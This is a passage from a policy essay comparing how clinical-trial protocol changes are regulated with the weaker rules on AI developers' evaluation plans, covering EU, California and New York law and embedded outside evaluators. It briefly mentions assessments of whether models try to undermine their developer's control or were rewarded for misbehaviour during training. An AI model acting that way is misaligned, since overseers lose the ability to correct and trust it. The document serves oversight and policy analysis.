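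Some changes also affected the evidence. A trial that switched midway from hospital to home blood-pressure readings would have two kinds of data. If the switch affected the pill and placebo groups equally, it would not by itself make the pill look better, because researchers would still be comparing similar people at the same time. Missing measurements are harder to deal with, especially if sicker participants miss more of them. The FDA asked sponsors to record which participants the disruption had affected and to analyse its effect on the results.

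The exception for urgent measures was designed for sudden events, and it suited a long pandemic less well. A sponsor can't reasonably ask permission before it cancels tomorrow's visits, but it can before it cancels visits six months away. The British requirement that sponsors follow an urgent measure with an application deals with this fairly well, since the measure starts at once and reviewers then consider whether it should continue. If a pandemic disease poses a serious risk to health, UK law also says the sponsor must send its written notice "as soon as possible" rather than within seven days.

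### Misuse, and the failure to use it

A sponsor has a reason to call an ordinary change urgent, because in the EU this could save it up to three months of waiting. The British procedure makes that difficult, because the sponsor has to explain the danger to an assessor within days and the later application can include only the urgent measure. A company that banned the antibiotic couldn't use the same application to drop an expensive blood test. Neither Article 54 nor the American exception has a rule this explicit, though a change that protects nobody wouldn't qualify under either.

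A change is harder to judge when it protects participants and also benefits the company. Suppose that several people over 75 faint after taking the blood-pressure pill, and the company stops giving it to that age group. This may be the right decision, but if the pill also works less well in older people, the change removes some of the worst results from the trial. The authorities should check for this even when the company's safety argument is sincere. They can accept the safety measure and still require the company to keep following these participants and include them in the analysis.

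The Rennes trial suggests that the opposite mistakes may be more dangerous. These are carrying on as usual and taking a safety measure but calling it something else, as Biotrial did when it described the suspension as a precaution. Current rules still give sponsors some incentive to mislabel safety measures. In the UK, a sponsor must call about an urgent safety measure within three days, but does not have to report a short pause for "logistical reasons" at all.

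Whether to stop before the facts are clear depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the drug caused the illness, *h* the harm that another dose would do if so, and *c* the cost of skipping that dose. Stopping is better on average if:

*p* × *h* > *c*

If the possible harm is 100 times as bad as missing a dose, a 1% chance of it is enough to justify withholding the dose. In Rennes, a missed dose would have done the healthy volunteers no medical harm and lost the companies some data, so even a weak suspicion justified waiting for news from the hospital. For a cancer patient whose tumour is shrinking, a missed dose could do serious harm, so the doctor would need stronger evidence. A sponsor that read "likely" in Article 54 as "more probable than not" would often wait too long to act.

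Nobody seems to have published a count of urgent safety measures and their causes, so it is hard to know how often they are misused or underused. UK regulators could probably produce one, because sponsors have to describe their urgent measures in annual safety reports. It would show how often sponsors acted and how often the MHRA disagreed. It would be much less useful for measuring underuse, because a dose that somebody should have withheld looks like any other dose in the records unless a participant becomes ill and an inspector goes back to check.

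## Does it matter whether a change was planned, or made after seeing results?

Suppose the blood-pressure protocol requires a reading at week 12 but doesn't specify what to do when a nurse takes two readings at that visit. The company adds an instruction for hospitals to use the average. Hardly anyone would object if it did this before the first participant joined. But suppose it first calculated the trial's result separately with the first reading, the second, the lower and the average, and found that the pill seemed to work only with the average. Adding the same instruction would then make the main result hard to believe.

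The rules described so far classify a change mostly by its subject and its likely effects. A reviewer can't tell from the new wording alone whether the sponsor planned the change from the start, or whether the person proposing it knows how the trial is going.

### Changes the protocol already provides for

In a trial with an adaptive design, the sponsor plans to change the trial in response to early results. The blood-pressure company might test two doses against placebo and write into the protocol that, once 200 people have finished, an independent board will drop whichever dose lowers blood pressure less. Dropping a treatment group would normally need approval. But the European Commission says that sponsors can make changes without new approval if the authorised protocol already describes and specifies them, unless the countries assessing the trial require it. The company could therefore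 drop the less effective dose without a new application.

This makes sense because the reviewers already knew that the trial might continue with either dose and found both versions acceptable. They could also check the statistics. If a company tests its results halfway through and again at the end, and declares success if either test crosses the usual 5% threshold, a useless drug has about an 8.3% chance of passing. Setting the threshold at about 2.9% for each test brings the overall chance back to 5%. Statisticians can calculate this because the plan specifies what will happen after every possible result. They can't calculate it for an improvised decision, because nobody knows what the person would have decided if the results had been different.

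A vague plan doesn't have these advantages. If a protocol said that the sponsor "may adjust the dose where appropriate", it would set no trigger or limit, so reviewers would have nothing specific to assess. The Commission doesn't explain how much detail is enough. A country's power to require a later approval is useful when the safety of a planned step, such as a move to a much higher dose, depends on data the trial hasn't collected yet.

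### Change control plans for medical AI

The FDA has a more detailed system for medical devices that use AI, such as software that checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. A manufacturer may want to retrain its software as it collects more images, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new marketing submission. The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how a manufacturer can have future changes reviewed together with the original device. The system covers changes to products for sale, not to trials, but it shows in detail what a pre-specified change needs to include.

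A predetermined change control plan has three parts:

- **The description of modifications** lists each change the manufacturer intends to make and the performance it expects. It also says whether the software will update itself or a person will make the change, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- **The modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the criteria for passing in advance.
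- **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will deal with the risks.

FDA's December 2024 edition of the guidance recommends including only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. In one of its hypothetical examples, software monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's.

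Comparing each update with the original device, rather than with the previous update, prevents small losses from adding up. If each update only had to come within two percentage points of the previous one, five updates could lower sensitivity from 95% to 85% while passing every test.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update under such a plan. The device, Fibresolve, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, so the software could not score well by recognising patients it had already seen.

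### What falls outside the plan

A manufacturer can skip the new submission only if the plan lists the change and the manufacturer follows the plan's methods. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

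In the intensive-care example, the manufacturer discovers that its retrained software can also predict instability before it begins. The plan contained no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can advertise the new ability. Likewise, a company whose software helps doctors assess skin lesions can't use its plan to release a version for patients.

Another example is closer to changing an evaluation. The plan for software that recommends ventilator settings allows retraining for a particular group of patients. The manufacturer retrains the software but has to use a different reference standard, the benchmark for judging whether its output is correct. Although the change to the software matches the plan, the manufacturer still needs a new submission because the FDA agreed to the change on the basis of a particular test.

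The plan itself is also hard to change, because the FDA expects that a manufacturer will generally need a new submission to modify it. Otherwise, a manufacturer whose update failed the pass criteria could relax them and release the update anyway. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek to have it seized.

Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Dabek and colleagues studied 794 AI devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. Dabek and colleagues called this a possible missed opportunity and said the barriers were still unidentified. One may be that companies find it hard to describe future improvements precisely enough for the FDA to assess them in advance. If so, pre-specified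 plans will only ever cover some useful changes, because many others are responses to surprises.

### ACTT-1 changes its primary endpoint

One such surprise came in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. ACTT-1, a US government trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir, began recruiting hospital patients in February 2020. Doctors then knew little about the course of the disease, as Yarahmadi, Dodd and colleagues (2025) describe in *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint*. The trial's primary endpoint was each patient's condition on day 15, on a scale from 1 (out of hospital with no limits on activities) to 8 (dead).

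Evidence from outside the trial then suggested that the illness could last longer than the organisers had expected. If remdesivir mainly helped people who recovered in the third or fourth week, an endpoint measured only on day 15 might miss the benefit. *Endpoints for randomized controlled clinical trials for COVID-19 treatments* (2020) says more generally that trials had to start quickly despite many uncertainties about a disease that could last from days to weeks.

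The endpoint changed in several steps:

- **20 February 2020.** The public registry listed the primary endpoint as patients' condition on day 15, on a seven-category scale.
- **20 March.** The registry entry changed to an eight-category scale, which divided hospital patients more finely, according to *Efficacy and harms of remdesivir for the treatment of COVID-19*.
- **22 March.** The trial's statisticians proposed a new primary endpoint, the time a patient took to recover. MDedge's *Outcomes Research in Review* explains that 72 participants had enrolled by then, and that the statisticians knew neither who was taking remdesivir nor any outcome data.
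- **2 April.** The amendment received approval.
- **20 April.** The new endpoint appeared in the public registry.
- **29 April.** The organisers announced that remdesivir had shortened recovery.

Someone who looked only at the registry would have seen a new primary endpoint appear nine days before the announcement that the trial had succeeded, which looks like the executive's proposal to move the blood-pressure endpoint to week 6. The best evidence that this change was different is the record of what the statisticians could have known on 22 March. Even if one of them had guessed who was taking the drug, they could have learned very little about its effect from 72 recent patients.

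The organisers also kept the original endpoint as an important secondary outcome, so readers could see what the trial would have found without the change. *Efficacy of antiviral therapies for COVID-19* gives both results. Patients on remdesivir recovered at 1.29 times the rate of those on placebo, and their odds of being in better condition on day 15 were 1.5 times as high. The drug looked effective on both measures. If it had succeeded only on the new one, many readers would have been suspicious, even though the reasons for the change would have been just as good.

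### An honest change can still affect the statistics

ACTT-1 changed its endpoint before any interim analysis. Yarahmadi and colleagues examine what happens if a trial changes its endpoint after an interim analysis of the original one, when the trial could have stopped early.

A trial that stops because of good day-15 results is more likely than average to have been lucky. People who are doing well on day 15 also tend to recover sooner, so some of the luck carries over to the new endpoint. An ordinary test of recovery time would then declare useless drugs effective too often. The statisticians could instead treat recovery time as if it had been the endpoint at every interim analysis, but this could make the test so strict that it misses a drug that works.

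Yarahmadi and colleagues calculate a threshold that accounts for how closely the two endpoints are related. They illustrate it with a simulated trial that stops at the third of five planned analyses, after 1,106 patients. The correlation between the two test statistics was about 0.72. To count as a success, the result for recovery time had to be at least 2.09 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.96 in a trial with a single analysis. The result was about 2.24, so the drug passed.

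The method works only if the reason for the change came from outside the trial. It can't correct for a sponsor that changed endpoints because the new one looked better, since nobody knows how many other endpoints the sponsor would have tried.

### Outcomes that change without notice

ACTT-1's organisers told readers about their new endpoint. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested how often other researchers do the same. They checked the trials published over six weeks in five leading medical journals: the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet*, *The BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. For each of 67 trials, they compared the outcomes in the published paper with those in the pre-trial protocol or, if that was unavailable, in the public registry. They accepted a changed outcome if the paper disclosed the change.

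On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and each added about five outcomes without saying that they were new. Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about 58 of the 67 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, a reporting guideline under which researchers should disclose and explain changes to their outcomes.

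The editors of *Annals* published the letters about their trials but criticised the method as too rigid, partly because registry entries can be incomplete. This objection is partly fair. ACTT-1's registry entry was 18 days behind its approved protocol, and a missing secondary outcome may appear in a later paper. But one sentence in the trial report about what changed and when could clear up most such misunderstandings.

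COMPare could not establish how many researchers had seen their results before they changed the outcomes. Readers of the papers couldn't either, which is the main harm of an undisclosed change. The problem seems to have persisted, since the more recent survey found major mismatches in about a quarter of gastroenterology and hepatology trials. Regulatory approval doesn't prevent this, because a sponsor can get permission for a new endpoint and still leave the change out of its paper.

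### The same edit, before and after

If the blood-pressure company chooses between week 6 and week 12 before seeing any results, a useless pill has a 5% chance of passing at either week. If the company looks at both results and keeps the better one, that chance rises, as in the earlier example with ten endpoints. The final protocol could have the same wording in either case.

The EU's definition of a substantial modification doesn't mention whether a change was made before or after seeing the results. Annex IV classifies changes to endpoints by type, regardless of what the sponsor knows, and the British conditions for Route B don't take this into account either. A sponsor that relied on these lists could add the sentence about averaging two readings after seeing the results, call it a clarification and only keep a record of it. One could argue that a change made with knowledge of the results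 does more damage to the reliability of the data, and is therefore more likely to count as substantial. On that reading, adding the sentence would be non-substantial before the results and substantial afterwards.

E9, the international guideline on trial statistics, deals with timing more directly. Under it, sponsors should finalise their analysis plan before they find out who received which treatment, and record when they did each. Regulators could extend this to all changes by requiring sponsors to state for each one whether anyone involved in the decision had seen results by treatment group. ACTT-1's statisticians could have stated this in one sentence. If someone had seen such results, even a clarification of how to measure or analyse an endpoint could go to reviewers first.

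Such a rule would have to allow for partial knowledge. A sponsor that expected 10% of all participants to have a stroke can learn that only 5% have, without learning which group had more strokes. It may then have a good reason to recruit more people. Sometimes, though, people can infer more than they should from combined figures. Doctors may also guess which patients are taking a drug if it often causes a dry cough.

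A change made after seeing the results can also be correct. Perhaps one hospital's blood-pressure monitor really was faulty, and the company noticed only because that hospital's results looked odd. The company could check the monitors at every hospital, including those with favourable results, and publish the analysis with and without the faulty readings. But if the pill succeeds only in the corrected analysis, it is safer to treat that as a reason for another trial than as proof that the pill works. The AI developer that wants to remove six test tasks after learning its model's score is in a similar position.

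### When an unapproved change becomes a serious breach

A sponsor that makes a substantial change without approval has not validly changed its protocol. MHRA's *Notification of Serious Breaches of GCP or the trial protocol* (2026) quotes the British rule, under which the binding protocol is the one modified according to the regulations. If a sponsor wrongly records a higher dose as a minor modification, every hospital that gives the new dose breaches the authorised protocol.

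In Britain, a breach is "serious" if it is likely to have a significant effect on participants or on the trial's scientific value. The test for a substantial modification is similar, so a sponsor that misclassified a substantial change will usually find it hard to argue that the breach was minor. A sponsor that only misfiled the correction of a misprint can record the mistake and fix it. Article 52 of the EU Regulation has a similar definition of a serious breach, which also covers participants' rights, and the same seven-day limit for reporting.

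The MHRA lists cases that sponsors and others have reported to it, with its verdict on each. These are the most relevant to changes:

| What happened | Serious breach? |
|---|---|
| A sponsor halted a first-in-human trial after a serious adverse event and applied to change the dosing, but never notified the urgent safety measure | Yes |
| A hospital repeatedly failed to reduce or stop the drug when laboratory results required it under the protocol | Yes |
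| Somebody changed participants' records without explanation, which made those participants eligible | Yes |
| A laboratory error spoiled one group's blood samples, and the sponsor had to recruit more people to measure a secondary endpoint | Yes |
| One hospital told participants about an approved new consent form two to three months late | No, unless the problem was systematic or participants missed important safety information |
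| A participant's visit took place on the wrong date | No |

In the first case, the sponsor eventually concluded that the drug had not caused the event, but the MHRA still classed the failure to report as a serious breach. The second case shows that a pre-specified change can be required as well as allowed. The protocol specified when to lower the dose, and the hospital ignored this for several participants over a year, even after a monitor had pointed out the first two failures.

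A sponsor with clear evidence of a serious breach should report it before finishing its investigation. The MHRA may just log the report, ask for more information, or send inspectors. In the worst cases it can consider suspending the trial or opening a criminal investigation. It can also take breaches into account when a company applies to sell the drug, so a change that damages the data may harm the company's application even if no participant was hurt.

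The MHRA's list consists of examples, so it doesn't show how often sponsors misclassify changes. None of the examples involves an endpoint that a sponsor changed after seeing the results, although that could clearly affect a trial's scientific value. Such a change may be harder for inspectors to detect than a wrong dose, which appears in the pharmacy records. The application and approval for a changed endpoint may both be in order, so the inspector would have to find out who had opened the unblinded data and when.

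## What rules already govern changes to AI evaluation plans?

An AI developer generally doesn't need permission from a public authority to drop six tasks from a model's hacking test. The EU and California have rules on how the largest AI companies document their safety work, and a similar law in New York takes effect on 1 January 2027. But these rules mainly concern a company's framework, its general policy on which dangers it tests for, which results would alarm it and how it would respond.

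An evaluation plan is more specific than a framework. A framework might commit the developer to testing whether each new model can break into computer networks, while the plan for one model sets the details, such as the 100 practice networks and the 20% threshold in the earlier example. The developer could replace half of the networks, or give the model less time on each, without changing its framework.

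### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but it does not explain how a company may change a protocol. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail. The Code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it.

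A company that signs must write a framework. According to the law firm BCLP, the company must reassess risks at least every 12 months, and more often if there is concern that the framework is inadequate or that the company isn't following it. Each new version needs a number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why. Within five business days of confirming the new version, the company must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but it doesn't have to wait for the office's approval.

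The Code comes closer to the tests themselves in its rules on Model Reports. A Model Report explains why the company considers one model's risks acceptable and describes the evaluations behind that judgement. The AI Office must normally receive it by the time the model goes on the market. The company has to update the report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The Code's examples include:

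- a material change in what the model can do, such as through further training or access to new tools
- a material change in how people use the model
- a serious incident or near miss
- developments that cast doubt on the evaluations, or a material improvement in evaluation methods

If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also describes the risk process as applying before both a first release and a significant update. The company must give the AI Office an updated report within five business days of confirming it. For its most capable models, the company must also provide an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

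The last trigger on the list is the most relevant to a test plan. Suppose researchers discover that the practice networks are much harder to break into than those of real companies. A model that failed the test might then be more dangerous than it appeared, and the developer would have to reconsider its Model Report because the risk assessment was in doubt. A change to the plan does not by itself trigger an update.

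The developer that wants to drop six tasks could therefore do so without the AI Office receiving any record of the change. If it drops them before it writes its first Model Report, it has no earlier report to update. The report would have to describe the test accurately, but it might accurately describe a 94-task test that the model passed with 19%. The Code does not require the developer to submit the plan before testing, so the AI Office would have no earlier version to compare with the report.

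Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to request information and access to models, and to order the recall of a model. The AI Office might still obtain earlier versions of a plan by requesting them, if the developer had kept them and somebody at the Office had a reason to suspect a change.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) is binding, unlike the EU's Code. Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes as companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue of more than $500 million. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework.

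If such a company makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define the term. But the framework must include the company's own criteria for updating it (Kilpatrick Townsend, 2025), so each company has some freedom to decide when to reconsider its rules.

The 30 days start when the developer changes its framework. Suppose the developer raises the framework's 20% threshold to 30% on 1 March, then on 10 March releases a model that scored 24%. Read literally, the law lets the developer wait until 31 March to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change. People could be using the model for three weeks before they learned that it would have failed under the old threshold.

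The company must also publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers topics from the model's release date and intended uses to assessments of catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Large developers have to summarise those assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. This duty applies to individual models, but a developer can summarise the final test without mentioning the original version of that test.

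Under SB 53, a company that promises in its framework not to change a pass rule after seeing a model's score breaks the law if it does change the rule, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the company decides whether to make that promise, and can later remove it by modifying the framework.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record specific tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing to amendments, which the state enacted in 2026. The amendments replaced most of the text with wording close to California's, including the duty to publish a modified framework with a justification within 30 days. Developers must therefore publish changes to their frameworks but don't need approval for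 them, and the final law has no procedure for changing the test plan for a single model.

### How companies change their own frameworks

Changes to a company's framework need internal approval. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has required its board of directors to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and advises the company's leaders on them. Google DeepMind has published successive versions of its Frontier Safety Framework and expects to keep revising it as research advances.

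These procedures can stop a single manager from rewriting the policy the week before a release. They are less useful against a change that benefits the whole company, because directors and executives also gain from a successful product. In a clinical trial, the equivalent would be a drug company's board approving a new primary endpoint.

OpenAI's 2025 framework also contains something like a pre-specified change. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that it first confirms that the risks have changed, announces the adjustment publicly and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The trigger is fairly clear, but the framework doesn't specify which safeguards the company might relax, or by how much, and a trial reviewer would probably want to know both in advance.

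The table shows how these rules apply when a developer raises a threshold written into its framework, and when it leaves the framework unchanged but drops six tasks from one model's test before release.

| Rule | Higher threshold in the framework | Six fewer tasks in one test |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Notify the AI Office within five business days | Describe the test in the Model Report, with no separate notice of the change |
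| California's SB 53 | Publish with a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | Summarise the assessment in the transparency report, with no separate notice |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish with a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | No separate notice |
| Company frameworks | Approval inside the company, then publication | Normally a decision for the company's own staff |

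The smaller-looking change gets much less scrutiny, although either could turn a score of 24% into a pass.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Outside evaluators are the most likely to notice a change to a test plan, but their rights come from contracts with the developers. Until recently, these contracts gave developers a great deal of control. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required evaluators to submit their publications for written approval. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve METR's post.

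Anthropic's older terms were similar. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that the company could veto METR's review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. It is reassuring that Anthropic did not use this power, but readers might not have learned of a review it had vetoed.

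In the autumn of 2026, both companies announced new arrangements for evaluators to work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their findings. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

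METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check it.

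OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one agreement:

- Its staff get six weeks of access from early December to a handful of models, selected internal evaluations and many records of earlier test runs.
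- They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.
- OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- An independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disagreements to it.

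Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many AI safety researchers consider the programme far short of what the company promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it does not meet Altman's pledge, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to do this at all.

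### Can an evaluator stop a change to a test?

Evaluators have some freedom to change their own tests. METR's first assessment at OpenAI concerns misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR would set its own priorities within that run and revise its searches, analyses and elicitation experiments as it went. This is sensible for an investigation, because an unexpected result may suggest a better experiment. But it also means that readers have no fixed protocol to compare with the final report.

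The evaluator's own choices can affect the result too. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that its measurement of the model's performance on software tasks depended heavily on how METR detected and treated certain results. METR isn't selling a product, so it has less reason than a trial sponsor to prefer one result. Readers would still want to know whether METR decided how to treat those results before or after calculating the score.

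Evaluators have much less power over the developer's tests. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it invited outside assessors to review how it estimated the worst that someone could do by retraining the models. OpenAI decided which of their recommendations to adopt and changed parts of its method. This is a useful precedent because outsiders influenced the test itself, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

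An evaluator can also withhold or revise its own opinion. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that argued Anthropic's models posed little risk of catastrophe through automating AI research. METR published both reviews with an appendix on the differences between them. It expected the final public report to contain the changes it had already seen, and promised another review if anything else materially affected its opinion. Anthropic could still change the report, but if it substantially changed the argument, METR would say that its earlier opinion was about a different one.

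Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a more structured assessment, in which six people will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. They will test four claims, including that training did not reward this behaviour. Writing down the claims first makes it easier to notice if somebody later changes them. OpenAI's definition of a safety claim also helps. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that a claim should include the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits.

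Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions to Apollo's team that colleagues replaced a difficult test after the model failed it. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from reports based on unconfirmed remarks, but it also means that Apollo needs records of the old test to report the change without OpenAI's confirmation.

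Even a published finding may not affect the release. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions. None of the published terms lets an evaluator veto a change to the developer's own tests.

### A "substantial modification" of the product

The AI Act uses the term "substantial modification" differently from EU trial law. In the Act, it applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. A change that the provider makes after the system is on the market is a substantial modification if it was not planned for in the initial conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A conformity assessment, which the provider often does itself, checks that a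 system meets the Act's requirements. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, a substantial modification will require a new assessment.

For systems that continue to learn after they go on the market, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and included it in the technical documentation for the initial assessment. This exemption resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans for medical devices.

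Both the definition and the exemption concern changes to the product. A company that retrains its recruitment software to rank applicants for a new kind of job may have made a substantial modification. Replacing the software's test for racial bias with an easier one would not meet the definition, because the AI system itself has not changed. The Act would still require the company to document its testing procedures, but that does not by itself require a new assessment whenever the procedures change. In SB 53, "substantially modified" also describes a product, the model.

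EU trial law, by contrast, covers changes to "any aspect of the clinical trial", which is itself a test. Applying the AI Act's definition to evaluation plans would therefore miss cases where a developer makes the test easier to pass without changing its model.

### What trials have and AI testing lacks

The most important difference is that nobody outside the company can refuse a change to a test plan. An EU country or an American review board can reject a new endpoint and leave the rest of the trial unchanged. The Commission can recall a model, but that is much more drastic, and the AI Office would be unlikely to recommend it over six disputed tasks. A developer that expects no response to small changes has less reason to avoid them than one that has to ask permission each time.

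AI law also has no definition that separates a significant change to a test from a trivial one. California's "material modification" standard is vague even for the frameworks it covers. Trial law is also vague in borderline cases, such as primary endpoints, where EU guidance is contradictory, but sponsors can consult a long list of examples. If an AI developer removes six faulty tasks and calls this maintenance, an evaluator who disagrees has no legal text to cite.

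The existing deadlines are for disclosing changes that a company has already made to its documents. None requires a developer to disclose a change to its evaluation plan before it runs the test or announces the result. Reviewers have no deadline to respond either. Developers would need one if they ever had to wait for approval, because a reviewer who took three months over a corrected prompt could delay a release for no good reason.

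Inspection is the least clear gap, because the AI Office can now demand information and METR's staff can look around inside Anthropic. METR may well see more of a developer's daily work than a trial inspector sees of a drug company's. But METR is there by agreement with the company, whereas an official inspector does not need the sponsor's consent. Trial inspectors can also ask for the trial master file, which contains the successive versions of the protocol. None of the AI rules requires a developer to keep a similar archive of its evaluation plans, with the date of each change and a note of who had seen the results. Without one, even an evaluator with an employee's access might not be able to tell whether the developer dropped the six tasks before or after it knew the score.

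## Which changes to an AI evaluation plan deserve which treatment?

No law yet classifies changes to an AI evaluation plan, so a developer and its outside reviewers would have to agree on their own rules. The rules proposed here adapt those for clinical trials to software. They assume that the reviewers approve the plan before testing starts and can refuse later changes, which is not how it works today.

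### Two questions about every change

The EU's definition of a substantial modification translates into two questions:

- Could the change alter the verdict, or the strength of the claim that the verdict supports?
- Could the change raise the risk to people outside the test?

If the answer to either question is yes, the developer should normally wait for approval. If both answers are no but the reviewers need to know about the change to follow the test, the developer should notify them. The developer can just record any other change in a dated log.

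The strength of the claim matters because a change can weaken the evidence without affecting the score. A model that solves 2 of 20 tasks scores the same as one that solves 20 of 200, but chance has a much larger effect on the result of the smaller test.

Some settings that look administrative can change an evaluation's conclusion. In Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, scores on the test Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. The research group Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and prompts) changed scores on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

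A change in grading can alter an evaluation's result even when the model's answers stay the same. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (Lu, Zhu and Li, 2026) compares two systems that extract relationships from documents. On the chosen measure, one system scored 0.031 higher than the other with the original answer key and 0.005 lower with a corrected key, effectively a tie. Ten of the 13 reversals in the paper came from changing the threshold at which a system commits to an answer.

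Renaming the categories in the same way in both the key and the answers provably leaves a standard accuracy score unchanged, because the same answers still match. This is a good model for changes that need only a record. The developer should be able to explain why such a change can't affect the result, not just say that it expects no effect.

The question about outsiders covers changes to containment, to access to a model whose safeguards are off, and to the conditions for shutting a test down. The equivalent of those conditions in a drug trial is its stopping rules, and the European Commission lists new stopping rules among the substantial modifications.

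Evaluation plans could follow the FDA's relaxed approach to changes that make a device trial safer. If a change can only make it harder for the model to pass, a notice should be enough. Waiting for approval would delay evidence of danger, and the developer has little reason to abuse the shortcut.

### Were the results known, and was the change planned?

A change to the test or its grading should normally move up a class, from a record to a notice or from a notice to approval, if anyone involved in the decision has seen results from the model. Changes that can't affect the result, or can only make the test harder to pass, can stay in their original class.

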